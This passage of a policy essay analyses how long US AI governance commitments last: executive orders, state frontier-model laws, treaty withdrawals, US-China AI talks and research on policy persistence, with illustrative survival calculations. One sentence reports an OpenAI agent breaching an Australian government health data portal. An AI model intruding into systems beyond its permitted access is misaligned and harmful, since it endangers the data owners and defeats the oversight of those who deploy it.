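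Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on a question for longer, and the states do not count this computation toward the threshold. The threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations even if those models are no longer near the frontier. The revenue test spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, but inflation and growth will slowly bring more of them above $500 million.

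The threshold is still useful because the most capable models will probably continue to exceed it for years, and the laws were written mainly for their developers. The more worrying gap is that it can miss cheaper models with abilities that only frontier models had a few years earlier. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

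Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep definitions up to date. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The office of the Governor of California (2025) promoted this requirement when he signed the law. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then adopt. New York's new office will report each year from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law.

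The EU gave its executive more freedom. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would base duties on a system's capabilities.

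Each of these alternatives has a drawback. A test based on abilities gives developers less warning, because they may not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether companies can work out early if they are covered and whether outsiders can check, and a simple numerical threshold makes both easier. If officials can change the definition, they can also weaken it. If Order 14110 had survived, the power to update its threshold would have let Trump's Commerce Department exempt almost every model.

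Leaving the decision to legislators avoids that danger but creates another. They would have to pass a bill to change a single number in SB 53, and opponents could use that bill to try to remove other duties.

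## Treaties and international pledges

On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump also ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change. The AI order ended that day, but the United States stayed in the Paris Agreement for another 372 days because the agreement requires a year's notice. A notice period is usually the main legal obstacle for a president who wants to drop an international commitment, and none of the AI commitments the United States has made to other governments has one.

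### How presidents leave agreements without Congress

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes a treaty but not how it ends one. In the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. Around 1900 they began to end them alone, which eventually became normal. Government lawyers defend this practice by arguing that the president speaks for the country in foreign affairs. Their opponents compare a treaty to a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone.

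Under international law, the president can withdraw the United States from an agreement by giving notice that follows the agreement's exit terms. Other governments therefore do not have to wait for Americans to settle whether a president can withdraw alone under domestic law.

Presidents are even freer to drop a political commitment, which is a legally nonbinding promise to another government. Congress has the most control over executive agreements that rest on a statute, because it can write the terms for leaving into the statute. It can also force a president to end an agreement. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto of a law that required his administration to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied.

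### What Goldwater v. Carter decided

In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with the People's Republic of China. The treaty required a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter could not end it alone. A trial judge agreed with them, but an appeals court sided with Carter, largely because the treaty had an exit clause that did not restrict who could use it.

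The Supreme Court threw out the case in December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended, but no majority agreed on the reasoning. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should leave to Congress and the president. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that view in his separate opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). He thought the case had come too early because neither chamber of Congress had voted against Carter's decision. The Court, he argued, should not step in if Congress "chooses not to confront the President". Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, and he relied on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, which most treaties do not involve.

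The Court therefore did not decide that a president may end any treaty alone. In a paper on the question, Wachtel finds virtually no controlling precedent. Later challenges failed, as Goldwater's had. In 1986 a judge dismissed a suit over a treaty with Nicaragua. Another judge later dismissed a suit by 32 representatives over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, partly because individual members of Congress had no standing to sue. The uncertainty helps presidents because a withdrawal goes ahead unless a court stops it.

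### What notice periods bought

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had no notice period. Iran agreed with six countries, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the document, and the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment. Obama carried out much of the American side by revoking all or part of five executive orders and by waiving sanctions laws for 120 days to a year at a time, so the American side was no more durable than Order 14110.

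Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. His Treasury Department gave companies up to 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, though the deal did not require a wind-down period. Some lawyers argued that a UN Security Council resolution had made parts of the deal binding. FAS's *Withdrawal from Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) called the legal basis for leaving "a bit murky and contested", but this doubt did not delay the withdrawal.

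Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement by executive action in 2016. The agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. His officials chose to follow the agreement's terms, so the country remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden rejoined in February 2021, after the country had spent 107 days outside the agreement.

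The three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal delayed only the first US exit. When Trump returned to office he could give notice immediately, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). In the meantime, the United States did little as a member and missed the UN climate conference in Brazil. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's climate office and dismissed its negotiators, while the Environmental Protection Agency withheld emissions data from the UN for the first time. Newsmax generally favours Trump, so it had little reason to exaggerate these cuts. The United States therefore remained a party to the agreement after it had largely stopped participating and had dismissed its negotiators, whereas some of the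 work under Order 14110 continued after the order was revoked.

Senate approval did not protect the UN climate convention any better, although the Senate had approved this 1992 treaty, the parent of the Paris Agreement, without a vote against. No other country has ever left the convention, but on 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave it, along with dozens of international organisations. The UN confirmed receiving formal notice, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The United States was therefore still a party in December 2026, though it had already stopped paying.

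Rejoining the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) may be harder than leaving it. Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* reports that experts disagree on whether a later president would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. Obama and Biden both relied on the convention to justify joining the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, according to WTOP News' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so Trump's exit could restrict his successors more than either agreement restricted him.

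Congress tried only to delay withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and even that failed. The treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory and required six months' notice of withdrawal. In December 2019 Congress required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving that notice. The Trump administration ignored this condition and gave notice on 22 May 2020, and the United States left on 22 November. The Justice Department later argued that Congress could not restrict the president in this way.

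If officials had notified Congress on 22 May 2020 and waited 120 days, they could not have given notice to the other parties until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. Biden was president by then and could have cancelled the withdrawal. He might have let it go ahead, since he decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russian violations. But because officials skipped the wait, he had to decide whether to rejoin the treaty instead of whether to stay in it, and the Air Force was by then retiring the planes it had used for the flights.

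Congress went further for NATO, passing a law in December 2023 that forbids the president to withdraw from the alliance without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending federal money on a withdrawal. Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two main sponsors.

This answers Powell's objection, because Congress has now confronted the president in advance. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2018 that such a law could put a president who left NATO anyway in the weakest position under Justice Jackson's framework. But the Justice Department could repeat its Open Skies argument, and a plaintiff would still need standing to sue. The law also cannot make a president defend an ally. He could keep the United States in NATO but withdraw the troops that make its promise to defend allies believable.

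| Agreement | Form | Notice required | Time from announcement to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | None |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | One year, and no notice in the first three years | 41 months |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | One year | 12 months |
| UN climate convention | Treaty | One year | Nearly 14 months |
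| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | Six months, plus 120 days under US law | Six months |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Treaty, with a 2023 law | One year, plus approval by the Senate or Congress | At least a year |

The table shows little relation between how many senators approved an agreement and how long it took to leave. The wording of the exit clause mattered more. The agreement that took longest to leave never went to the Senate, and leaving took that long only because Trump's officials chose to respect the clause. They could have left both climate agreements within a year by withdrawing from the convention in 2017, because a country that leaves the convention also leaves the Paris Agreement.

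### The summit declarations and the European convention

At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI safety. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on research into the risks and on policy. The declaration set no duties or deadlines, so a new president could stop taking part without having to withdraw from anything. It led to further summits and to an international scientific report on AI safety, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Britain commissioned the report and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, so it did not depend on American leadership.

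About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain's refusal is weak evidence that it had turned against AI safety, since the declaration dealt mainly with access, sustainability and jobs. The American refusal marked a sharper change, because Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

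The Biden administration also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Countries that ratify the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Even if the United States ratified it, the convention would do little to control frontier models, because it exempts national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies.

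A country that has signed a treaty but not become a party to it has only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once the country makes clear that it will not join. Biden left office without ratifying the convention, so Trump could end the duty with a letter, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty on the International Criminal Court.

The United States looks unlikely to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. On 28 September 2026 it notified the council that it would leave the council's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026). That step did not cancel the US signature on the AI convention, but it suggests the administration is not seeking new obligations through the council.

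### What the United States and China have promised each other

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, published by 24 часа, reports that China used the talks partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

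Biden had 65 days left in office. The agreement was a political statement with no way to check compliance, and it did not require the United States to change anything, since a 2022 Pentagon review had already adopted the same policy. Trump had no obvious reason to abandon it. But according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, it led to little further cooperation before 2026.

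Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was partly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The talks planned for September would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). His administration was therefore restarting a process that Biden had begun.

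After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China listed the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus, with the next round of talks due in November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

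The channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. Neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both governments want early warning of an accident, so the channel is more likely to last than a promise that only one side values, but either government could stop answering without breaking any law.

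Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An automated air defence system that fires at one incoming missile might violate the first version but not the second. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to check for which version the leaders meant.

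An unwritten understanding depends heavily on the people who reached it. At the start of the meeting, Trump assured Xi that there would never be trouble between them "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will inherit no document showing what he agreed to. Chinese officials may remember the understanding differently.

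| AI commitment | Form | What a new president must do to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political declaration | Stop taking part |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified by the US | Send a letter |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political statement | Change the policy |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Political commitment | Stop attending and answering |
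| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 | Oral, by Bessent's account | Nothing formal |

### What other countries can add

An international commitment can still influence a president who is legally free to leave it, because other countries may respond. The United States loses the most from that response when each side has been giving the other something valuable. Iran started exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, a year after Trump left it, and Russia followed the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in 2021. After the American exits from the Paris Agreement, by contrast, the other parties stayed, so the United States kept much of the benefit of their efforts without making its own. An AI agreement that limited what both the United States and China could build would be more like the Iran deal, because an American exit would free China from the limits too. The present dialogue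 requires so little of either side that neither would lose much by ending it.

Such a response deters only a president who expects it and thinks the agreement is worth keeping. Trump thought the Iran deal was bad for the United States, so the risk of losing it did not deter him.

Inspection depends less on the US president, at least when it takes place in another country. The International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting Iranian sites after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, until Iran restricted its access in 2021. Inspectors would depend much more on the US government's cooperation to enter American data centres. Even good inspection would mainly reveal hidden violations, so it would add little if a president left an agreement openly. No current AI commitment between the United States and China includes inspection.

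The effect on reputation is the hardest to judge. China was a party to the Iran deal that Trump left and still opened an AI dialogue with him, so a broken promise evidently does not prevent new ones, though it may make them smaller. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, but he attributed this to competition in AI, not to doubts about whether Americans keep their word. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) treats new American limits on AI chips and the changing politics in Washington as threats to the wider truce between the two countries.

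### What domestic law has to add

An AI treaty would need a statute to have much effect on American companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but inspectors needed access to private chemical plants, and Congress did not pass the law to provide that access until October 1998. A treaty on frontier models would raise the same problem, because private companies own most of the models and computing clusters that inspectors would want to see.

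Such a statute can also outlast the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president who withdraws from an agreement does not repeal the law implementing it, unless Congress wrote that law to expire with the agreement, as it has for several trade deals. Congress could therefore require developers to keep admitting inspectors or reporting incidents after a withdrawal. It could also follow the NATO law and forbid the president to withdraw without its approval.

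It would be hard to get two thirds of the Senate to approve a new treaty. Even after their gains in November, Democrats will be about 11 senators short. Trump would first have to negotiate the treaty, and he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Congress could instead approve an executive agreement by ordinary legislation, which needs fewer Senate votes, but Trump would have to support that too.

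The incident channel with China needs a domestic law sooner. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's systems would be a likely trigger, whereas Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the one Australia reported, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, would fit Triolo's description but might not cause the kind of harm Chan described.

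The United States has no general federal reporting duty of this kind. California's law requires reports to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is too slow for an emergency warning to Beijing. Federal officials may hear sooner from companies that have promised to keep them informed, but cannot count on it. Congress could create a federal reporting duty without a treaty, and American officials would still get the warnings if the dialogue with China ended.

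## What the cases show about durability, and how a plan can allow for it

The legal form of a commitment on AI only partly determined how long it lasted. BIS's final rule on chip exports had less effect than OMB's guidance to agencies, and Colorado's legislators replaced a statute before anyone had to comply with it.

| Case | Legal form | Time to make | Time to undo | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
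| Order 14110 | Executive order | One signature | One signature, after 448 days | Some staff, guidance and definitions |
| OMB's safeguards for agencies | Guidance | 150 days | Replaced after a year | Most of the structure, with weaker duties |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Condition on research funding | Six months | Sent for revision nine days after its start date | Voluntary screening |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | Proposed rule | 317 days to a draft | Never finished | The statutory power to survey companies |
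| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | No public draft | Four months to non-enforcement, 22 to repeal | Two provisions on chips |
| US and UK safety institutes | Decision by officials or ministers | No vote needed | Renamed, not closed | Testing of new models |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | A year after the veto of a stricter bill | Still in force | All the main duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Six months from passage to signature | 98 days to amend | Disclosure and incident reports, without the ban on unsafe releases |
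| Colorado's AI Act | State statute | One legislative session | Two years to replace | Notice to the people affected |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | EU regulation | Over three years | Eight months to postpone | The duties themselves, with later start dates |
| Paris Agreement, second US membership | Executive agreement | 30 days to rejoin | 372 days | The other members' commitments |

The commitments that kept most of their substance had support beyond their own text. For example, Congress had required OMB to issue a memorandum on AI, and both presidents wanted someone in government to test models. The effort that went into making a commitment was a less reliable sign that it would last. The EU postponed part of a law it had spent years making, while the safety institutes, which could be set up without a vote, kept testing models.

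A dozen cases can mislead, though. Most of these involve one technology over three years, and several became well known only because someone attacked them. Political scientists have studied far larger samples, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

### How long executive orders usually last

Most executive orders outlive the presidency that produced them. Presidents issued roughly 6,500 between 1937 and January 2021 and revoked about 1,600 of them, according to Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts*. An order had an 11% chance, on average, of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

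In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied why orders are revoked, using survival analysis, which here estimates the risk that an order still in force will end in a given year. For orders from 1937 to 2013, the risk was higher when the sitting president disagreed with the one who had signed the order. Orders signed while the president was in conflict with Congress lasted longer. Thrower's later *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to the higher quality of such orders and the wider consensus behind them.

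Order 14110 fits the first finding better than the second. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, so by Thrower's account it should have been somewhat more durable than most.

The second finding is also less reliable. Lowande and Poznansky found errors in the original data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting them changed little, but changing the control variables could make most of the effects positive, negative or too uncertain to tell which. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust. They also point out that one order Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. It cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive, so the totals partly reflect the routine removal of outdated orders.

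Recent presidents have revoked orders more readily than earlier ones. Trump signed 220 orders in his first term, and by January 2025 presidents had revoked 72 of them, or 33%. Trump revoked a few of the 72 himself, but the 220 also include orders that no successor would have reason to revoke, such as those closing federal offices on Christmas Eve. In their first year in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and Obama revoked nine of Bush's. Trump revoked 67 orders on his first day back in office in 2025. The long-run average therefore probably understates the risk of revocation for an order that the other party has campaigned against.

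### How long laws, agencies and treaties last

Laws last longer, though they change more often than people tend to assume. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal programmes created from 1971 onwards. A podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, summarises the results. Each year in its first decade, a programme had a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. Around 15% ended within 20 years. Programmes that got through their first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

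New York and Colorado changed their AI laws before the main duties began, so these laws are extreme examples of the pattern of early risk. The pattern also gives some reason to think that SB 53 will become more secure if it lasts into the 2030s.

A law's durability also depends on who supported it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws if diverse coalitions had passed them, while strong, unified coalitions could entrench what they wanted. This weakens the case for relying on bipartisan backing to protect an AI law. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and a compromise bill may need amending because it left hard questions open.

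In all these studies, popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, so their survival may owe little to passing. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem by comparing more than 800 state policies that had narrowly won or narrowly lost a referendum since 1900. A measure that won 51% of the vote differs little from one that won 49%, so if far more of the winners are in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. He found that passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He thinks the main reason is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over.

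A narrow defeat in a legislature is more damaging than it looks, because the proposal may not come back for a generation. But policies that affected more people or got more news coverage persisted less, and AI policy now gets a lot of coverage.

Government agencies are less permanent than people often assume. Lewis (2002), in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*, found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was a main cause. Herbert Kaufman concluded in 1976 that most agencies survive, but he looked only at those in cabinet departments. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians must learn what an agency does before they decide to end it. The risk of termination therefore rises until about five years after an agency's creation, then falls. CAISI will be five years old in November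 2028, two months before the next inauguration.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that treaties last longer than executive agreements and attributes the difference to the political effort of getting the Senate's consent. This can be true even though Senate approval hardly slowed Trump's exits. A president who spends months collecting 67 votes must care a good deal about the agreement, so choosing a treaty can signal lasting support even if it does little to stop a successor who wants to leave.

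### Credible commitment

Economists call a promise credible if breaking it would be hard or damaging for whoever holds power later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can fail to keep a good policy even when its goals never change. In one example, a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain can announce that it won't pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the sensible choice. People foresee this, so they build anyway.

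With executive orders, the president may also change, and the new one may never have wanted the policy. Companies can foresee this, and their expectation that a rule will not last can help end it. A developer that expects the next president to end a reporting duty has little reason to hire staff for it, and few people will defend a duty that nobody has prepared for. In Colorado, businesses that waited to prepare turned out to be right.

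Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, argues that politicians who know their opponents will one day run an agency protect it by writing detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into law and leaving officials little discretion. Opponents with enough votes to demand a compromise add provisions that make the agency easier to obstruct. Neither side is trying mainly to build an agency that works well.

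The states face the same trade-off with their fixed computation thresholds, which no hostile official can loosen and no friendly one can update.

In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) address the different problem of how a well-meaning president can win the trust of a public that cannot see his motives. They suggest he could appoint members of the other party, hand decisions to independent commissions, publish how he makes decisions, act jointly with other countries, or choose policies that his own party dislikes. These methods work because a president with bad motives loses more by using them than one with good motives does.

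The Trump administration could have used some of them in 2026, for instance by publishing its testing framework. Such self-restraint makes a president's promises more credible while he is in office. It does much less for promises meant to outlast his presidency, because it does not bind his successor, who can dismiss the commission and stop publishing.

### A worked comparison of an order and a law

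A calculation with illustrative figures helps show how much speed is worth. Suppose a president can sign an order today that has a 0.6 chance of surviving each inauguration. A bill with the same content has only a 0.15 chance of becoming law, but once passed it has a 0.95 chance of surviving each inauguration. After *n* inaugurations, the order is in force with probability 0.6ⁿ and the law with probability 0.15 × 0.95ⁿ.

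| Inaugurations | Order | Attempt at a law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The order is more likely than the law to be in force through the first four inaugurations, or about 16 years. Over the five terms that follow these inaugurations, the order is in force for 1.4 terms on average and the law for 0.6. The law's total time in force does not overtake the order's until the fifteenth inauguration, about 60 years on. Someone who expects the greatest danger from AI in the next ten years should therefore value an order more than its poor long-term prospects suggest.

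The assumed survival rate for the law is close to what the evidence suggests. A programme with a 1% yearly risk of termination has a 0.96 chance of lasting four years. Its chance of lasting that long without a substantial change is lower, about 0.83, and the changes to the RAISE Act show how much can be lost through such changes. For the order, 0.6 is too low if the order is typical and perhaps too high if it is contested. A constant rate also ignores that a commitment becomes safer the longer it survives. Trump's 2020 order on federal AI lasted through a president of the other party, and by then it was unlikely to be a target.

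A president can both sign the order and pursue the bill. If the two outcomes are independent and *p* is the chance that the bill passes, the probability that at least one is in force is 1 − (1 − 0.6ⁿ)(1 − *p* × 0.95ⁿ). The main question is whether signing the order makes Congress less likely to act, lowering *p* below 0.15.

| Inaugurations | Law attempted alone | Both, *p* still 0.15 | Both, *p* falls to 0.10 | Both, *p* falls to 0.05 |
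|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

After five inaugurations, the order leaves the policy worse off only if it cuts the bill's chances by about two thirds. After ten inaugurations, or 40 years, the order is almost certainly no longer in force, so signing it leaves the policy worse off if *p* falls from 0.15 to below 0.14. The order could also help the bill. California and New York, for example, copied their definition of a frontier model from Order 14110. If an order raised *p* to 0.20, the chance that the policy is in force after five inaugurations would be 0.22.

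### Whether to act by order

The main argument for using an executive order is speed. BIS surveyed AI developers 88 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, while Congress had still passed no general law on frontier models three years after the signing. Orders are also easy to correct, so officials can start with a first guess, such as Biden's computation threshold, and revise it as they learn.

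Easy reversal also has some value. Supporters of Order 14110 regret how quickly Trump ended it, but a later president could end his order against state AI laws just as quickly.

One argument against acting by executive order is that the work may be wasted. Agencies spent much of 2024 on work that the next administration had to review, suspend or redo. An order may also make Congress less likely to act, because members who think the executive branch has dealt with a problem have less reason to spend time on it. Adam Thierer makes the stronger claim that Biden's order derailed a bipartisan effort. The evidence for this is thin, since committees in both houses still approved bills on the safety institute in 2024, but nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the order.

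A third objection is consistent with Freitas-Groff's explanation of why policies persist. If policies last because people stop thinking about them, an order that becomes a campaign issue, as Biden's did, is less likely to last.

On balance, an executive order makes sense for work that is useful even if it lasts only one term, such as surveying developers, testing models or hiring specialists, but not for a duty that companies must spend years preparing for. Whoever drafts the order should draft the accompanying bill at the same time, because a president's support in Congress is usually strongest early in the term, and a bill introduced after the midterm elections may have no chance of passing.

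### Published plans that need a willing president

Several well-known plans for AI safety rely heavily on American presidents, though usually without estimating how long their cooperation would last.

*Defense in Depth* (Gladstone AI, 2024), a report commissioned by the State Department, recommends starting with interim safeguards that the executive branch can put in place quickly, including controls on the supply of advanced chips. Congress would later create a regulatory agency and a licensing system. This sequence is sensible and is roughly what Biden's officials hoped for, but if the presidency changes hands before Congress acts, the plan loses the interim safeguards with nothing yet in place to succeed them. That happened to Biden's programme within a year of the report.

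*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which states hold back from seeking decisive power through AI because they fear that rivals would sabotage the project. It also calls on governments to track advanced chips closely and keep them from dangerous users. These chip controls depend on export rules like the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Deterrence depends less on any one president, because China does not need American consent to be able to sabotage an American project. But the American threat is credible only if the president seems willing to carry it out, and a new president might set different limits.

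*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024) relies least on executive orders. It proposes that countries pass laws to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, and then agree on an international system of control. Twenty years covers five inaugurations. At the survival rate used in the calculation, a law that passed would have a 0.77 chance of lasting that long, which is high for AI policy. The weaker steps are getting Congress and the president to enact the law, getting a president to negotiate a treaty, and keeping later presidents in it. Unlike SB 53, a ban would cost developers more each year as their abilities improved, so the lobbying against it would probably grow as well.

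A plan can need a president's help and still be the best one available, but each of these plans would be stronger if it specified what should already be in place when a hostile president takes office.

### Finishing early and using statutes

The easiest remedy is to start rules early. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have to finish a rule by about July 2032 to prevent the next Congress from using the Congressional Review Act to overturn it, and companies should have to start complying well before January 2033. If a new rule takes as long as BIS's reporting rule did, plus time for comments and revision, officials should begin in the first half of the term. Finishing early still may not save an export rule, or a rule that nobody is willing to defend in court.

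A statute gives stronger protection, but what it says matters more than its existence, as the loosely worded 2020 law on federal AI showed. A law for CAISI would therefore have to spell out the protections the centre needs, but as Moe warned, each protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. The EU partly addresses this problem by setting the duties in law and letting officials adjust the threshold.

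### Several jurisdictions

If several governments impose the same duty, it can outlast the loss of any one law. Suppose that three states have similar laws, each with a 0.7 chance of being in force in ten years. If each law's survival were independent of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.3³, or 0.97. But Congress can override all three at once, and a 0.2 chance that it does so lowers the figure to 0.78. Adding a law outside the United States, such as one in the EU, raises it to 0.93 if that law also has a 0.7 chance of surviving. These numbers are again invented, but they illustrate why a fourth American state would add less protection than one foreign government.

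The extra protection is worth less if the surviving duty is weak. A published safety framework in California does not replace early testing by UK AISI, and a European duty may not apply to a model that a company uses only inside the United States. Companies also reasonably object to filing duplicate reports in different formats. States could reduce this duplication by accepting one another's reports, as SB 53 already allows for some federal reports.

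### Support from the other party

Research is divided on whether bipartisanship makes policy last. Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that a mixed coalition will produce a law that Congress later amends, while Thrower's suggest that conflict and compromise help an order last. The AI cases suggest that bipartisanship helps when the next administration can claim the policy as its own. OMB's officials could keep many safeguards in 2025 because Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in 2020. General goodwill did little, as the polls on Order 14110 and the unanimous committee vote on CAISI show.

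A drafter can act on this by citing the other party's earlier orders, using that party's vocabulary where the substance allows, and leaving out unrelated disputes. Biden put frontier models, equity and immigration for AI researchers in a single order, so Trump could revoke all of it with one line. If Biden had issued separate orders, Trump could still have revoked each one, but he would have had to decide specifically whether to revoke the part on biological weapons. However, a narrow order attracts fewer allies when it is new.

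Wide consultation inside government may also help an order last. Thrower reports that Andrew Rudalevige, who has studied how presidents draft orders, found preliminary evidence that orders tend to survive longer when agencies deliberate over them for longer. But wider consultation would have taken more time, and Biden's officials were already short of time.

### People, and results that stay

Some results of an executive order are hard to reverse, even if a later president revokes it. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that directly move, release or assign people and property from those that set rules or ask for reports. Presidents had revoked 21% of the first kind and 30% of the second. In 2015, for instance, Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the Pentagon had passed to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical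 effect on what the police received. By then the military had scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan it had blown up some of the vehicles in target practice.

Most of Order 14110 was of the second kind, as are most modern orders. Only about one in five orders since the Reagan years has had direct consequences of this sort. A future order could include more of them. For example, a later administration cannot make a published testing method secret again. A computer cluster built for safety research also remains after an election, although a later administration can repurpose it or cut its funding.

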